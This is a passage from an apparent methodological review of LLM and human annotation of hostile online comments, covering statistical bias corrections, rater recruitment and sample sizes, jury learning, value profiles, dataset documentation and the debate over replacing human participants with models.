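A researcher can correct a model's bias without knowing its cause. People label a random sample of the texts, the researcher measures the model's average error in that sample, and subtracts it from the result for the whole collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

corrected estimate = average machine label − average of (machine label − human label) in the sample

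Take the forum where friends trade mock insults. Members consider 10 percent of its comments hostile, but a model labels 520 of 2,000 comments, or 26 percent, as hostile. The researcher picks 200 comments at random and asks members to label them. Suppose that the model called 52 of these hostile and members called 20 hostile, because the model raised 36 false alarms and missed 4 hostile comments. Its average error is (36 − 4) / 200, or 16 points, so the corrected estimate is

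0.26 − 0.16 = 10 percent

The 200 human labels alone would also have given 10 percent, so the machine labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. Here, adding them and applying the correction raises the standard error from 2.1 points to 3.1, because the model's many mistakes add noise. A better model, with only four false alarms and two misses in the sample, would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points, about the same as using 440 human labels alone.

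Later versions of the method multiply every machine label in the formula by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. For the poor model in the example, the best weight is about 0.25, which lowers the standard error only from 2.1 to 2.0 points.

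Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, make the correction text by text, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. They call the method design-based supervised learning. It has four steps:

1. People label a random sample in which the researcher knows each text's chance of selection.
2. A second model learns from this sample to predict the human label, using the machine label and any other information about the text. The researcher splits the sample into parts so that this model never predicts a text it has learned from.
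3. Each text in the sample receives a corrected label, and every other text keeps its prediction:

   corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

4. The researcher runs the regression on these labels.

In the example, each comment had a one in ten chance of selection. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model's own label be the prediction, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. A false alarm becomes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1, or −9, and a missed hostile comment becomes 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1, or 10. These odd values arise because each sampled comment stands in for ten. The average over the forum is

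(520 − 36 × 10 + 4 × 10) / 2,000 = 10 percent

The method requires every text to have some chance of being selected for human labeling, which rules out giving people only the comments that look difficult. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, it needs human labels from every forum in a comparison. At 200 labels per forum, the study of fifty subreddits would need 10,000.

*Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) shows why separate samples matter on Reddit. Comments with the same classifier score were much more likely to be political in a political subreddit than elsewhere, so the researchers adjusted the scores separately for each kind of subreddit. They did not do this for the Perspective scores behind the title's claim about toxicity.

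### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. One contained 500 texts labelled for toxicity, on which the language model was only 57 percent accurate. The toxicity estimate from its labels alone was wrong by 35 points on average. With 100 human labels, the method removed nearly all of this bias. But its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, so the machine labels added almost nothing to accuracy. On a task about misinformation, where the model was 78 percent accurate, the method reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

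A possible improvement is to have people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, while still giving every text a known chance of selection. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) tested this method on politeness, stance and political bias. In these tests, the method always gave more precise estimates than human labels alone, whereas choosing texts without regard to the model's confidence sometimes gave less precise ones.

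Baumann and colleagues compared 21 combinations of methods for choosing which texts humans label, using those labels and selecting a model. Simply replacing some machine labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30 to 38 percent. The method that targets likely errors reduced it to the expected 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and machine labels without correction.

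Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels was the safest approach on average, and it reduced the overall risk to about 20 percent. A correction with the right weight should in theory do at least as well, but researchers have to estimate the weight from a limited sample, and some of the models were so poor that their labels added little except noise. Better models should make the corrections more useful, as in the forum example.

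### Whose labels supply the correction

Like any correction based on gold labels, these methods pull the estimate towards the judgments of whoever supplied the labels, so they don't remove a bias that every rater shares. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the gold labels as the truth, while Egami and colleagues warn that their method can be sensitive to errors in them.

Suppose outsiders label the 200 comments from the mock-insult forum and call 50 of them hostile because they take the insults at face value. The model's average error now appears to be (52 − 50) / 200, or one percentage point, and the corrected estimate is 25 percent. The researcher would probably conclude that the model was accurate.

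Improving the model's agreement with the raters doesn't solve this problem either. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) notes that closer agreement with imperfect human labels may not bring a model closer to the truth. Xu and colleagues warn that pushing agreement too far on ambiguous tasks can fit a model to the raters' biases.

The formulas work for any group of raters, so researchers can choose whose standard to measure. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) estimates how many comments the general public would find toxic. The public's standard is reasonable for comparing whole platforms, but not for measuring what one forum's members find hostile. Weighting the raters to match a population, as *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends, can reduce an imbalance in the pool but can't supply the views of people missing from it.

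If members supply the labels, they don't need to agree. When one randomly chosen member labels each sampled comment, the corrected figure estimates the average share of members who would call a comment hostile, and minority views count in proportion to how many members hold them. A researcher could also run the correction twice, once with members' labels and once with outsiders'. In the example, the results would be 10 and 25 percent, and the 15-point difference would come from the choice of raters, not from the model.

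## Tests of other ways to recruit, model and document raters

Researchers can use statistical correction to extend members' judgements to a whole forum, but they first have to find members who will label comments. The number they need depends on whether they want to describe one comment or the whole forum.

### How many raters a community needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a subreddit's members would call one comment hostile, to within 10 percentage points and with 95 percent confidence. If opinion is evenly split, which is the hardest case, the number of raters needed is

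n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

At that rate, the 100,000 comments in the hostility study would need 9.6 million ratings.

Estimating the forum's average takes far fewer labels. If 96 randomly chosen members each label a different random comment, the average has the same 10-point margin, and all fifty subreddits would need only 4,800 labels. No single comment would have a reliable label, but ranking forums doesn't require one.

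The saving depends on having many different raters. The table shows the margin of error for 400 labels on 400 different comments, assuming that members would call 30 percent of comments hostile on average and that differences in personal strictness account for a fifth of the variation between labels.

| Members who label | Comments each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 5.7 points |
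| 40 | 10 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 40 | 13.3 points |
| 4 | 100 | 20.5 points |

Ten members who label 40 comments each produce about four times as many labels as 96 members who label one each, but they give a worse estimate. These margins of error account only for random sampling error. If the members who volunteer are unusually hard to offend, recruiting more volunteers won't correct that bias.

### Quotas, members and moderators

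A quota reserves a share of a rater pool for a particular group. If a quota raises the members' share of the pool from 10 to 50 percent, then for the remark that most outsiders but few members find rude, the chance that a majority of three raters label it rude falls from 59 to 35 percent. That is still well above the 10 percent chance when all three raters are members.

Quotas also work only if researchers can find enough people to fill them. D3CODE reserved places for older raters but still recruited too few of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Readers of a small forum are even harder to find. If one crowd worker in 200 reads a given subreddit, finding 96 readers means screening about 19,000 people, so recruiting in the subreddit itself would be more practical.

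Some evidence beyond the three comparisons of members and outsiders supports recruiting people with direct experience. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which raters with ties to the community labelled the posts significantly differently from social work graduate students trained for the task. But inside knowledge can also mislead raters. In another study they cite, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a medical relationship as stated in a text when it wasn't, because they already knew it was true. A forum's regulars could similarly read hostility into a mild comment because they know its author.

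Moderators know their forum's rules, and their past removals are free labels of a kind. But a forum with ten moderators can't do better than the ten-person row of the table, even if the moderators are typical members. They may not be typical, since they delete jokes that readers upvote.

### A separate output for each rater

Recruiting varied raters achieves little if a majority vote then discards the minority's labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, proposed a model that takes the vote only after predicting every rater's label for a new post. Shared layers turn the post into numbers, which then go to a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that rater's labels.

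They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. The model's F1 score against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training it took 22 minutes, one more than the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each rater took 158 minutes and gave an F1 score of only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

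The F1 score rose, but only one of the two measures it combines improved. Precision, the share of flagged posts that the majority also called hateful, rose from 50 to 59 percent, while recall, the share of hateful posts that the model caught, fell from 69 to 60 percent. Most of the false alarms that the new model avoided were posts containing slurs, names of social groups or similar words. It might therefore treat a forum with reclaimed slurs more fairly, but it would also miss more abuse.

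The new model did better than the majority-trained one on two of six emotions in Reddit posts and worse on the other four. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the new model did better on four and worse on two, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped. The method therefore suits projects in which a few people each label thousands of posts, but estimating a forum's average requires many people who each label a few.

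A clearer benefit is that the model can identify contested posts. On Gab, the variance among its 18 predicted labels, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.17 when its majority prediction was wrong and 0.05 when it was right. A researcher could send posts with high variance to community members, but this would miss an in-joke that all 18 raters misread in the same way.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. This outperformed both majority labels and separate models for each rater, and it took less training than the separate models. Grouping also eases the shortage of labels per person, because each group's model can use the labels of all its members.

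### Choosing a jury

When a multi-annotator model ends in a majority vote, the largest group still decides. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the person running the system choose whose predictions count. Its model learns from a comment's text, the groups each rater belongs to and the rater's own labels. It then predicts how that rater would score a new comment, much as a film recommender predicts how a viewer would rate a film. The training data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

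Suppose a researcher studying a forum where women discuss harassment asks for a jury of six women and six men. The system draws twelve matching raters from the dataset and predicts their scores for a comment:

women: 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 (average 1.33)

men: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 (average 0.50)

The jury's average is 11 / 12, or 0.92. Gordon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if its average is 1 or higher, so this one doesn't count as toxic. The system repeats the draw (100 times in their tests) and reports the median jury's verdict, so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the outcome.

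It can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. With eight women and four men who score like those above, the average is

(8 × 1.33 + 4 × 0.50) / 12 = 1.06

and the comment becomes toxic. The voting rule matters as much as the seats. Eight of the original twelve jurors gave a score of at least 1, so if each juror simply voted "toxic" or "not toxic", the original jury would have called the comment toxic.

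The model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one score per comment. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.87 to 0.60 for White raters, so the gap shrank from 0.25 points to 0.05.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to design juries for an invented platform, and analysed the answers of 16. Compared with the original data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments, typically the more divisive ones.

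Some of that 13.6 percent probably comes from the jury model's greater accuracy rather than from who sat on the juries. The model predicts average scores with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, so some verdicts would have changed even with the original mix of raters. Running the jury model with that mix would have separated the two causes. The trial also doesn't show whether the new verdicts were closer to any real community's judgements.

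The main obstacle for the fifty subreddits is that the dataset does not record which forums people use. It records race, gender, politics, age and similar traits, and a researcher can fill seats only from groups that it records.

### Learning from a rater's past labels

In Gordon and colleagues' model, individual raters' labels reduced error more than group membership did. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement and individual labels for the other 0.20.

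Even the 0.09 may overstate how much groups contribute. In *Beyond Demographics*, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 147,648 labels by 2,614 American raters, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), identification number, or both.

When the model predicted known raters' labels on new texts, demographics helped a little and the identification number helped much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. Neither helped noticeably when the model predicted labels by people absent from its training data.

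To explain the difference, the researchers compared raters by how many others shared their combination of traits. Demographics improved predictions for raters whose combination was unique in the data, but hardly at all for those who shared theirs with many others. For example, only one rater of offensiveness was a non-binary White person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. Because that description identifies a single person, the model learns that person's rating habits.

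This agrees with the 2023 study of toxicity labels by Orlikowski and other colleagues, and like that study, it doesn't show that groups never differ. The data also did not include politics. *Beyond Demographics* cites a contrary study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

An identification number is useless for a newcomer, but a few of the newcomer's labels are not. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past labels and write a short description of the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, trained on other people, then used the description to predict the person's remaining labels. They measured how much of the useful information survived the summary:

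share kept = (error with no information − error with profile) / (error with no information − error with past labels)

If the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the past labels and 0.93 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.07 of the 0.10 reduction in error, or 70 percent. On all four of the larger datasets, it kept over 70 percent. The improvement in the predictions can still be small, as in this example, where the profile lowers the error only from 1.00 to 0.93.

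Demographics added little except on a political opinion survey, where party leaning was highly informative. On toxicity ratings of chatbot conversations, sorting people into two profiles kept 60 percent of the information. The two profiles differed mainly in overall sensitivity to toxicity. With four profiles, people of every demographic group were spread almost evenly among them. On hate speech, a few profiles kept much less of the information, so people may disagree there for more varied reasons.

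A researcher could apply this to a forum by asking several hundred members to label a handful of comments each and having the model predict how they would label the rest. The researcher would need to check these predictions, because when Sorensen and colleagues simulated a population of raters to predict which texts people would disagree about, their predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in actual agreement.

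*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition in which 15 teams predicted label distributions, individual raters' labels or both, on up to four datasets. Six teams made both kinds of prediction on all four datasets. The top-ranked system overall, by Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, gave a language model as many of each rater's past labels as would fit in the prompt. Those examples improved predictions considerably, while raters' demographics made almost no difference. Some smaller models did benefit from demographics, particularly nationality and ethnicity.

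The irony dataset is the closest to the problem of in-jokes. It contains 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages.

| Predicting irony | Best system | Always giving the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels wrong | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Average error in the share of raters who said "ironic" | about 21 points | about 26 points |

The best system was only slightly better than the simple rule on individual labels, and no other team's system was significantly better. The second row is harder to judge because each exchange had only about five raters. If 30 percent of people would find a reply ironic, the share among five random raters differs from 30 percent by about 17 points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by that much.

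Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how the systems would handle new raters, as they would have to when a forum gains members.

### Writing down who the raters were

Documentation costs much less than recruitment. Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets, a 25-question form for people who publish labelled datasets. The table gives examples of what a researcher would record in the hostility study.

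| Stage | Questions | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 | The exact instructions, which judgements are subjective, and what raters knew beforehand about the risks |
| Raters | 6 | Whose views the researcher sought or screened out, and whether members of the fifty subreddits took part |
| Platform | 5 | Where the raters came from, what they earned and how they could raise problems |
| Analysis | 4 | Who disagreed with whom, and how separate ratings became one label |
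| Release | 5 | What could make the labels outdated, and whether raters can withdraw theirs |

Few published datasets could supply these answers, since only 12 of the 63 offensive-language datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review described their annotators in detail.

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an invented project on toxic tweets, but they don't test whether filling it in leads to better labels. In the example, researchers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, then reject anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic. The second step removes people who disagree with the researchers, much as ValueNet's qualifying test may have done, but someone who reads the completed form would know about the step and could allow for it.

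The questions are about human raters. A researcher using an LLM annotator would also have to record the model's version, the date, the prompt and any persona, since changing any of these can change the labels.

### Stereotypes, distress and privacy

Recruiting by demographic group can stereotype people if a researcher treats one Black rater as speaking for all Black readers. Gordon and colleagues try to prevent this by modelling individuals and showing how each juror compares with the rest of their group. Sorensen and colleagues argue that describing people by values is also fairer, because people can choose their values but not where they were born. However, a value profile is a guess based on a few labels, and different sets of values could explain the same labels. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct their own profiles, and accept that researchers still need demographic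 records to find out whether a model works worse for some groups.

Members of small groups can end up doing far more of the unpleasant work than other raters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 raters belong to a group, and a researcher wants them to supply half of 10,000 labels. Each member then labels 100 comments, while each of the other raters labels about five. If the comments attack the group, each member reads about twenty times as much of that abuse as an outsider does.

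Díaz and colleagues say careless recruitment of this kind may be a form of "predatory inclusion", or inclusion on exploitative terms. They cite a survey in which 94 percent of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. They recommend telling raters about the risks in advance, paying fairly and choosing platforms that offer support. Researchers who need only a forum's average can also ask each member to read only a few comments.

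Protecting raters' privacy while documenting who they are is harder. If a model can identify a rater from a unique combination of age, race, gender and education, an acquaintance may be able to do the same and then read everything that person labelled. Sexual orientation is especially sensitive, but researchers need it to test how gay and straight raters differ. Publishing only totals for the whole pool would protect raters, but it would have prevented the re-analyses by Maurer and colleagues, which showed how uncertain many demographic effects are.

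### Who chooses the jury

Jury learning makes the choice of raters visible, but a person still has to choose them. Of the 16 moderators, 13 said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and 10 had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. One had reduced the seats of groups that might harm minorities. These aims are defensible, but they lead to different juries and therefore to different accounts of the same forum.

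Gordon and colleagues admit that a person who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They propose that organisations publish their juries' composition and let anyone try out alternatives. Researchers could also try many juries and pick the one that gives the result they want, as they can with prompts and models. Choosing the jury before seeing any results, ideally with the forum's members, would reduce this risk.

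### The case against replacing participants

Some researchers propose using models in place of people to avoid the difficulties of recruitment. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 such proposals, including three commercial products and Gilardi and colleagues' paper on ChatGPT. Ten were in favour overall, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data and six mentioned protecting people from harm.

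Agnew and colleagues first list practical problems. Models invent facts and represent minority opinions poorly, and a model that isn't retrained still reflects the attitudes in its training data after people's attitudes change. They accept that better models may overcome these problems.

Their main argument, which would apply even to an accurate model, is that participation should give people some power over a project. A participant can refuse, complain, withdraw data or report misconduct to a journalist, and a model that stands in for the participant does none of this. Simulating a marginalised group to make data more diverse therefore still excludes the group itself.

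Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers understand people's answers by imagining themselves in the respondents' position. If an alien clicked "2" on a preference scale, a researcher would have no grounds for treating the click as a preference. They think a model's answer raises the same difficulty.

The argument about power is strongest where participants help decide what a study measures, for example when members of r/RoastMe explain what "hostile" should mean there. It is weaker for ordinary crowd work, because workers who label comments for a stranger have little power to lose. Díaz and colleagues describe reports that Amazon suspended the accounts of workers after they criticised the company. Agnew and colleagues themselves say that involving people isn't enough to represent them, so their standard also counts against much existing human annotation.

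Defenders of LLM annotators mostly respond to criticism by making narrower claims for the models. Even Amin and colleagues, who defend LLM annotators, want people to check the models' estimates. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) supports using models as simulators that complement human participants but can't replace them. Orlikowski and colleagues see no clear case for replacing people in general, but accept limited uses such as pilot studies and testing annotation guidelines.

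Agnew and colleagues' practical objections undercut every motive for using models except protecting people from harm. A researcher could test a codebook on a model first, so that community members don't read hateful comments under instructions that turn out to be unclear. Agnew and colleagues add that some communities may want to give up such work altogether, and that researchers should ask them.
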